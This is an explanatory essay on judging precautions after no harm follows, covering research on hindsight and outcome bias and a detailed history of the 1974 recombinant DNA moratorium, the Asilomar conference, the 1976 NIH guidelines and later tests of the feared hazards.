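# Precautions later ridiculed as needless: the recombinant DNA moratorium, the Apollo lunar quarantine and the staged release of GPT-2

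## How to judge a precaution after no harm appears

A precaution is a measure people take against a harm that may never happen. Its drawbacks are certain and immediate, such as halted work, people kept in isolation or a finished product left unpublished. If the harm doesn't appear, somebody usually says the precaution achieved nothing. A verdict of overcaution is a later judgment that a precaution was unnecessary, excessive or foolish.

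Three precautions have become standard examples of what critics later called overreaction. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which involve splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1969 NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon to guard against back contamination, the bringing of organisms from another world to Earth. In 2019 OpenAI chose a staged release for GPT-2, a program that writes text. It held back the full version and published progressively larger ones while watching for misuse. The feared harm did not appear in any of the three cases.

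Whether the critics are right depends on what they mean. The word "overreaction" runs together four questions:

1. Did the hazard exist?
2. Was the fear reasonable at the time?
3. Did the precaution work?
4. Was it worth its cost?

Researchers may need decades to learn whether a hazard existed. A warning was a false alarm if later evidence shows that the hazard did not exist. The absence of visible harm is not enough to show this, because a real hazard may cause no visible harm if people were lucky, the precaution worked, or there was too little exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity, over some period, in which the hazard could have caused visible harm.

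A fear was reasonable at the time if the evidence, stakes and options that the decision-makers had, or could readily have obtained, justified it. Not knowing an easily available figure doesn't excuse a committee that never looked it up. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, a psychology paper, similarly limits an evaluation to the information the decision-maker had or failed to obtain, and how the decision-maker processed it.

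An engineering inspection can often show whether a precaution worked. For example, an inspector can find a leak in a quarantine building even if there was never a germ inside. To judge whether the precaution was worth the burden it imposed, one has to multiply the chance of the harm, as it looked beforehand, by the size of the harm and by the share of the risk that the measure would remove, then compare the result with that burden. The choice is also harder to justify if a less burdensome measure would have removed nearly as much risk.

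Hurricane Bertha shows how the answers can differ. In 1996 it missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. If a family on the South Carolina coast had driven inland before it arrived, the hazard they fled would have been real, and their fear would have been reasonable if the forecast put their town in the storm's possible path. Leaving would have kept them clear of the water had the storm hit, though this was never tested. Two nights in a motel would probably have been worth the money, but a year's lease on an inland house would not. If the family had stayed and only taped their windows, their fear would have been just as reasonable, but the precaution would have been close to useless. If they had fled because of a horoscope, the hazard would still have been real, but they would have had no good reason to fear it.

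Families who have paid for a precaution do not always resent it afterwards. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes how the researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people's responses to Hurricane Fran to see whether Hurricane Bertha's miss earlier that year had produced a "cry wolf" effect. They found no evidence of one.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing how things turned out can distort a judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome seemed beforehand, once we know it happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming president, and who decided after his victory that the chance had been at least 80%. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the outcome gives no information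 about what the person deciding knew at the time.

Hindsight bias changes what a critic thinks the odds were when the decision was made. Outcome bias can occur even when the critic doesn't dispute the odds. A critic may accept that the chance of disaster was one in ten and still think less of the person who guarded against it because the disaster did not come. The same critic can have both biases.

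Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. Others were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, though for most of these groups it had not. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points.

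Fischhoff also describes a study, conducted with Ruth Beyth, of how people remember their predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. For events that had not happened, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they had. People who once took a danger seriously may likewise come to believe, if the harm never occurs, that they never took it very seriously.

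Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In an earlier review, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17, which converts to nearly the same size. They calculated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some settings and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others.

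Direct replications of Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. The replication atlas in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, from 2021 (890 participants, d = 0.60), and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other also measured depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may use the same data. Either way, a critic who says a danger was obviously remote may be showing hindsight bias, but nobody can assume so.

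### Outcome bias and the bypass operation

The standard evidence on outcome bias comes from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In Experiment 1, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Baron and Hershey chose 8% after a pilot study, to make the decision look hard. The man's physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds in one version of the case, while in another the man dies.

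The students rated each decision on a seven-point scale, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) through 0 (as good as the opposite decision) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions included a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. When the patient himself made the choice, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75. So a death lowered the rating of the physician's decision from mildly correct to about as good as its opposite, even though everyone had known that the risk of death was 8%.

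The average gap across all seven pairs of cases was 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every pair and gave them the same mark in nearly half the comparisons, often because they remembered their earlier answer. The last eight students also said whether they should have taken outcomes into account. One was unsure, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could copy their answer from one version to another.

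| Study | Who decided | Mean after success | Mean after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The newer effects are much larger, though the change of design makes a strict comparison unreliable. Aiyer and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the difference: their participants had to answer factual questions about the case before rating the decision, including whether the operation had succeeded, and this may have drawn their attention to the outcome. The replication also tested only one scenario. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiments cannot show how much success raised the ratings and how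 much failure lowered them.

Unlike the students of 1988, the 2023 participants generally thought that outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the averages in the four groups ranged from 4.13 to 4.49. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a difference of d = 0.64.

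This makes the word "bias" harder to justify. Baron and Hershey's seven students broke a rule they accepted, but most of the later participants accepted no such rule. Calling those participants biased requires a separate argument that information nobody could have had when choosing cannot make the choice worse. Baron and Hershey make this argument, and it is a good one, but no rating experiment can establish it.

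Outcomes also affected how much people trusted a decision maker. In Experiment 5, 111 students imagined a partner who chose decks of cards for them both, and each would win $20 if the card was red. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. In some of the losing versions, the partner had chosen better, by abandoning an unknown deck after it produced a black card.

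### When an outcome may properly count

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge may use an outcome as a clue to what only the decider knew. They call this actor information, and distinguish it from information that only the later judge has and information that both have. If a space shuttle explodes and the public knows nothing else, people can reasonably guess at first that someone made a bad decision, since engineers may have seen warning signs that outsiders had not. The outcome is a more useful clue when deciders have a motive to hide what they knew. This exception does not apply to the bypass case, because the students were given the 8% figure and everything else the physician had to go on.

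When no harm follows a precaution, it becomes somewhat more likely that the evidence of danger was always weak and that the people who acted on it could have seen this. But the absence of harm is only a substitute for evidence that someone judging the decision lacks. Where letters, minutes and test results survive, we can read what the deciders knew, and the outcome adds very little. A company's private tests are harder to inspect than a public committee's papers, so the outcome is more useful for judging a company's decision.

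Baron and Hershey remark that societies do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A precaution followed by no harm may therefore never get the careful review of documents that follows a disaster, and its reputation forms from memory and anecdote.

### What carries over to a precaution followed by no harm

Most of these experiments concern blame after something went wrong, such as a man dying after surgery, so their findings do not fully apply to a quarantine with no germs in it. One reason is that the absence of harm is a good outcome, so outcome bias alone ought to make people think better of the precaution that came before it.

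People sometimes rate a useless precaution above the correct decision to skip it, even when no harm appears. In Experiment 2, 41 students rated decisions from −30 to 30. One case described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who had agreed with her physician not to treat at once unless the chance was 20% or more. The available X-ray carried costs and dangers, and it was so inaccurate that even a positive result would not raise the chance to 20%, so the right choice was to skip it. When the woman turned out to have no cancer, a physician who had ordered the X-ray got an average rating of 16.8, while one who had skipped it got −1.0. Public officials may expect voters to judge them in the same way. WYSO's *To Dodge Blame, Officials Prepare Public For Worst* (2011) reports the psychologist Peter McGraw's argument that officials who warned of Hurricane Irene had to consider how people would judge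 them afterwards as well as the weather.

To judge a precaution excessive, people have to compare the losses it caused with what would have happened without it. Experiment 3 comes closest to this. Forty students judged a man who took $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300, to be settled by a fair roulette wheel. They rated his decision 15.1 on the same wide scale when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. His rating was lower when the safe choice turned out to be unnecessary, although the odds were the same in both cases.

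The rating did not fall far, however. At 9.3 it was still favourable, and slightly better than the 7.5 the students gave a man who took the gamble and won. Across all such pairs in the experiment, learning what the rejected option would have paid shifted ratings by about 5 points, half as much as a difference in what the man actually received did. So outcome bias can lower people's opinion of a sensible precaution, but the heavy ridicule that some precautions attract probably has other causes too.

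The roulette case differs from the historical cases in two ways. First, the students learned what the rejected gamble would have paid, but nobody learns what would have happened without a moratorium or a quarantine. If no harm appears, there may have been no hazard or the precaution may have worked, and a critic needs other evidence to tell which. Second, the students knew the odds exactly, so they learned nothing about them from one more spin. With a poorly understood hazard, people can learn a great deal from years without harm, depending on the exposure. Fischhoff accepts that a judge who has seen several wars just like the Gurkha campaign may rightly revise the odds after another one. Such evidence can help a judge assess whether the hazard exists and whether the next precaution is justified, but the people who took the first precaution did not have it.

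Hindsight bias does not prove any particular critic wrong. Some precautions were foolish when people adopted them, and a defender who answers every objection with "hindsight" still has to show what the deciders knew. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. An experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for this. People who first judged an outcome with full hindsight, and then answered again as if in foresight, lowered their average estimate of its probability from 58.9% to 49.2%. For a historical case, reconstructing past perspectives means starting from documents people wrote before they knew the outcome.

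## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the rules that followed

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA. This moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of this research, issued stricter rules. The rules covered far more work than the moratorium had and lasted much longer, so criticism of one does not necessarily apply to the other.

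### How to grow a foreign gene in bacteria

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from their chromosome. A bacterium copies its plasmids and passes them on when it divides. If a researcher inserts a foreign gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants will carry the gene too.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out the usual steps for recombining DNA. The researcher opens the plasmid ring with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. This can leave "sticky" ends, which pair with matching ends on other DNA. The researcher cuts up the foreign DNA in the same way and mixes it with the opened plasmids. Some pieces join, and another enzyme seals the gaps. The researcher then puts the recombined plasmids into host bacteria, picks out the cells that have the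 wanted gene and lets them multiply.

Joining DNA from different sources became easy in 1972 and 1973. The biochemist Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends. Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen used it to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Cohen recalls in *The Manipulation of Genes* that they soon did the same with genes from an unrelated bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, and then, with other colleagues, from a toad. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had developed an earlier, much more laborious method, said the new one "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations.

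Biologists used *E. coli* because they knew it better than almost any other organism. The standard laboratory strain, K-12, came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. But other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

Several things would have to happen for a spliced gene to hurt anyone outside the laboratory. A worker would have to take in some of the bacteria, which would then have to settle in the gut or pass their plasmid to bacteria already living there. The gene would then have to work in its new host and do something harmful. It was quite plausible that a worker would take in the bacteria. In his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, describes molecular biologists who handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged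 pipettes. There was little evidence on the later steps.

### Berg's plan for a monkey tumour virus

The worry first centred on a single experiment. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg wanted to use it to carry genes into mammalian cells. In a related project, Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined his laboratory in December 1970, planned to splice SV40 DNA into a plasmid and grow it in *E. coli* to study what the virus's genes did.

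Mertz described this plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of her instructors, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg on June 28. He objected that Berg's group would be putting the genes of a possible human cancer virus into a kind of bacterium that lives in people. Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he told his laboratory to postpone the step that involved *E. coli*. His group still joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in the test tube and reported the result in 1972, but it did not put the product into bacteria.

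According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had never meant to put his recombinants into bacteria. But Fredrickson describes a plan to do so, as does Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Yi draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz.

Scientists already had some evidence about how dangerous SV40 was, because millions of people had received early polio vaccines contaminated with it. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for a first, less famous meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans, and no sign that people who had received the contaminated vaccine had more cancer or different kinds of it, though they recognised the need for a fuller study. These findings were reassuring about the virus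 itself, but they were much weaker evidence about gut bacteria carrying its genes, to which nobody had ever been exposed.

### From the Gordon conference to the Berg letter

The alarm spread beyond SV40 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, which met in New Hampshire from June 11 to 15, 1973. Boyer explained what EcoRI could do and described the joined resistance plasmids, and someone exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. The chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning.

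The remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In a draft of the letter, Singer and Söll (1973) told its president that a majority considered some hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked the Academy to set up a study committee, which could recommend actions or guidelines if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop work.

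The Academy put Berg in charge. Meanwhile, other laboratories were writing to him and Cohen for plasmids. Some of the requests came from people planning the same sort of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he told Time magazine in *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked". When he questioned callers about their plans, he also found that some had not thought about the risks at all.

On April 17, 1974, Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and the virologist David Baltimore. Berg later recalled that Norton Zinder, another of the six, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. An international conference was planned for the following winter, but a public request to hold off could take effect sooner.

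None of the seven was a plasmid specialist. Fredrickson, relying on a book by the journalist John Lear, recounts that Cohen feared the group would single out his field and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign theirs, and Boyer and two more Stanford scientists also signed. The eleven signatories therefore included Cohen and Boyer, who had made gene splicing easy and would now have to hold back some of their own work.

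### What the letter asked scientists to put off

The Academy released the letter at a press conference on July 18, 1974, and the journal *Science* printed it on July 26. In the letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two numbered types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that their strain did not already have. It also included new plasmids that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
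- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or any other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

The signatories asked scientists to "carefully weigh", but not to stop, experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They urged caution because the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences also found in some tumour viruses.

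Accounts of the moratorium disagree on whether it covered two types of experiment or three. The letter lists two. Counting resistance and toxins separately gives three without changing what the moratorium covered. Adding the experiments with animal DNA also gives three, but this is a mistake, since it turns advice to think carefully about them into a ban. The National Library of Medicine overstates the scope even more, describing a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general.

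The signatories also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules spreading and write guidelines. Finally, they asked for an international meeting early in 1975.

Their evidence showed that the technique worked. Toad DNA had copied itself stably inside *E. coli*, and the bacteria had made RNA, the working copy of a gene, from it. Fruit-fly DNA had been inserted into both plasmids and bacteriophages. They also described in general terms where *E. coli* lives and how it exchanges genes. None of the sources they cited tested whether a recombinant organism could harm anyone. Apart from the Gordon conference letter, the sources were all reports of successful splicing or unpublished results of the same kind.

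The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few experimental data. They expected the pause to delay some worthwhile experiments and possibly end others, and they knew the dangers to people would be hard to assess. There is little in the text to support the charge that they presented speculation as fact. It is more reasonable to ask whether speculation of this quality justified a halt. In its favour, the halt was narrow and temporary, and the signatories linked it to a meeting only months away.

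Most other gene splicing could continue. Researchers could move genes between bacteria if they created no new resistance or toxin, and could grow fruit-fly or toad genes if they had considered it first. Distillations describes research around the world as "put on ice", and some laboratories may have stopped more than the signatories asked. But the organisers of the 1975 conference later described research in these months as more limited, so it had not ceased.

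Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but everyone observed it, according to Berg and Singer (1995) in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, though both helped organise the pause and the conference. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, publicly promised to stop his ongoing Type 1 experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for some tighter limits. French officials applied similar limits when they reviewed grants that summer. In London, the bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was annoyed, partly because the version in *Nature* omitted a word and seemed to ban research he had been doing for years.

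### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the participants included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg had chosen the scientists, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

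Three working groups had to prepare recommendations, one on plasmids and bacteriophages, one on animal viruses and one on DNA from animals and other complex organisms. The first group presented a long, cautious report. Anderson, who had investigated epidemics of gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience.

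Anderson had a point, because the main question was whether a laboratory strain of *E. coli* could survive in people and spread its plasmids, and specialists in infectious disease were better placed to answer it than most of those in the room. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented experimental evidence that the K-12 strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. Fredrickson judges that the debate moved too fast for people to take this in. The scientists at Asilomar therefore made limited use of the reassuring evidence available, though it did not cover every case that worried them.

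Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the moratorium without restrictions like those the plasmid group had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the recommendations would harden into law.

Others thought the scientists were not being careful enough. Most of the group on animal viruses believed that work could resume under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, wrote a dissent insisting that researchers also wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group accepted the need for both kinds of protection. Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed it.

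On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for accidents and that government would insist on a role. That night the organisers wrote a provisional statement. The next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, called for a vote on whether to end the pause and let work resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed.

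Only four or five people voted against the full statement at the end. Watson, Lederberg and Cohen were among them, and Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later said they had also voted against it. Their reasons differed. Cohen protested that he could not support a text he had not seen in its final wording. Anderson thought the conference faintly comic but voted in favour because he had not had time to consider everything and felt the matter should stay open.

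### Matching the barriers to the risk

The organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), wrote the published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment as closely as possible. Containment means barriers that keep a possibly dangerous organism from escaping or from surviving outside. Physical containment relies on equipment, buildings and careful habits. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, uses host bacteria and carriers too weakened to thrive outside a laboratory, so it still offers protection when somebody spills a flask.

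| Estimated risk | Main physical barriers | Host bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Only ones with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
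| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory |

Experiments that joined DNA from bacteria known to swap genes in nature usually counted as minimal risk, and most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals counted as low risk. Random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds required moderate containment because they might include hidden viruses able to infect people. Most DNA from animal viruses, including the tumour viruses of Type 2, also required moderate containment.

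The conference still wanted scientists to put off three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture containing recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

When the moratorium ended, scientists generally could not resume experiments with tumour viruses immediately, because the new rules allowed most of them only in weakened hosts that were still being developed. A virologist who had stopped such experiments in July 1974 might still have been unable to resume them in March 1975.

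Berg and colleagues wrote that scientists had little information on how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and even less on whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Scientists knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying genes from complex organisms could infect animals or people. Berg and colleagues called for research on these questions and allowed that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. They therefore wanted strict standards at first, which later assessments could change.

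### The NIH guidelines of June 1976

NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA met the day after Asilomar and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then took sixteen months to produce detailed guidelines. The committee published a draft in the summer of 1975, and many critics wrote in, most of them to say it was too lax. The committee revised the text, and NIH held a public hearing in February 1976.

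Fredrickson issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, and they took effect at once. NIH (1976) announced that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. There were four levels of physical containment:

- **P1:** standard good practice in microbiology.
- **P2:** some extra precautions, such as limiting airborne droplets.
- **P3:** a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings.
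- **P4:** the air locks, protective clothing and showers that scientists use with the most dangerous known germs.

Work with *E. coli* also had three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with suitable plasmids or bacteriophages. EK2 meant a weakened version in which, on average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 system whose safety researchers had confirmed in animal tests. Each experiment needed both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier would remain if the other failed.

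The table compares how some experiments in *E. coli* were treated at each stage. "Unsorted" DNA is a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's genes, which NIH considered riskier than a single purified gene.

| DNA to put into *E. coli* | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes for very potent bacterial toxins | Defer | Defer | Barred |
| SV40 | Defer | Moderate risk, weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
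| Unsorted monkey DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate risk, weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Unsorted bird DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate risk, weakened host | P3 with EK2 |
| Unsorted DNA from a non-poisonous fish | Weigh carefully | Low risk, safest available host | P2 with EK2 |

The moratorium had never covered the experiments in the last three rows, yet by 1976 all of them required a certified weakened strain. The rules for monkey DNA were especially hard to meet. In January 1977, Singer noted that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. The work could therefore be done only in P4 laboratories, and there were few of them. Mertz's old plan was now allowed in principle, but only under the same conditions.

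NIH barred six classes of work altogether:

1. recombinants with DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk;
2. deliberate transfer of genes for very potent toxins, such as those of botulism, diphtheria and snake venom;
3. recombinants likely to make a plant disease more severe or able to attack more species;
4. deliberate release of any recombinant organism into the environment;
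5. transfer of drug resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally, if this could make a medical, veterinary or agricultural drug less useful;
6. cultures of more than 10 litres when the recombinant DNA was known to make harmful products, though the committee could grant exceptions.

This list was longer than the one from Asilomar. At Asilomar, for example, the scientists had allowed some experiments that extended the drug resistance of human germs, under moderate or high containment. British officials had written guidelines that were broadly similar to the American ones but did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

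NIH took these precautions even though it suspected that most recombinant bacteria would not last long in the wild. In its draft impact statement, it reasoned that useless foreign genes would usually slow a bacterium's growth. If a new strain made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to about one in a million within roughly 200 generations, or little more than a week at one generation an hour. Antibiotic resistance was an exception because it can help a bacterium survive. NIH also acknowledged in the statement that nobody knew of a hazardous organism created by the technique.

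Singer explains that the levels were still so high because the estimates of danger were speculative. The drafters therefore chose to start with strict containment and relax it only when substantial evidence justified doing so, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted looser rules. This is a defensible way to begin, but how much harm it does depends on how quickly somebody gathers the evidence and acts on it.

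The guidelines were not law, and the original version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later agreed to apply them to the work they funded, but private companies could choose whether to comply.

The moratorium ran from July 1974 to February 1975. By Fredrickson's account, NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions that began at Asilomar until the end of 1978.

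## How the recombinant DNA hazards were tested and the moratorium was judged

In July 1974 nobody knew whether bacteria carrying spliced genes could hurt anyone. Over the next five years, researchers fed laboratory *E. coli* to volunteers, asked specialists in infectious disease what the bacteria could do, and gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a tumour virus. The results were mostly reassuring and changed the minds of many people who had called for caution, but the researchers did not test every fear behind the moratorium.

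### Feeding K-12 to volunteers

Most of the feared accidents required K-12, the laboratory strain, to settle in a person's gut or pass on its plasmids there. Researchers could test this without splicing any genes, because ordinary K-12 is harmless to swallow. Anderson and Smith, the British scientists who had presented reassuring evidence at Asilomar, each published a study in *Nature* in 1975 in which volunteers swallowed large numbers of K-12 and researchers looked for the bacteria in their stools. K-12 disappeared within about a week, and it seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria.

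These studies addressed the fear that K-12 would colonise laboratory workers and spread from them to the public. They were less informative about people taking antibiotics, because a drug that kills most gut bacteria favours any that carry a resistance gene. They also could not show what a harmful foreign gene might do in the few days before the bacteria died out.

Ordinary K-12 was a poorer coloniser than many biologists had feared. For riskier experiments, NIH relied on containment by specially weakened strains. These turned out to be less weakened than scientists had believed, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley on what the episode could teach people worried about artificial intelligence.

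### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977 a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, considered whether foreign DNA could make K-12 dangerous. The participants included the specialists in infectious disease whom Anderson had found missing from the plasmid group at Asilomar. The NIH official Bernard Talbot wrote in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the participants agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

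One reason is that the change is small. Talbot notes that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a bacterium that has thousands of its own. To cause an epidemic, a germ has to reach new hosts, persist inside them, withstand their defences and damage them. K-12 has lost much of what a wild strain needs to live in the gut, and one added gene is very unlikely to make up for that.

Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, who chaired the workshop, described the agreement more narrowly in his report to NIH. He said the participants thought that K-12 could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. A worker who swallowed bacteria that made a potent toxin might still fall ill without infecting anybody else. The workshop also relied mainly on expert judgment about one strain, so NIH learned little from it about other bacteria that researchers might want to use as hosts.

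### Bacteria carrying a mouse tumour virus

The controversy had begun with Berg's plan to put the genes of a tumour virus into *E. coli*. NIH scientists tested whether such bacteria could infect an animal, using polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters but is not known to infect people. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues published the results in two papers in *Science* in March 1979.

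Researchers inserted the complete DNA of the polyoma virus into a plasmid and grew the plasmid in a weakened strain of E. coli K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. To detect even a mild infection, they tested the animals' blood for antibodies against polyoma. None of the mice became infected with the virus.

The viral DNA could still infect mice, however, when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it by itself. They also inserted polyoma DNA into a bacteriophage. Phages carrying two copies joined end to end could infect mice by injection, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. The experiments were strong evidence against the original fear that a worker who swallowed the bacteria would catch the virus, but they also showed that the danger depended on how the viral DNA was arranged and how it entered the body.

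Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, later found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists planned the test. Grist, an environmental magazine that sided strongly with her, reports that the virologists discussed using hardier bacteria, which would have made the test more demanding. They chose the weakened strain after one of them conceded that hardier bacteria made more sense scientifically but would take them "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

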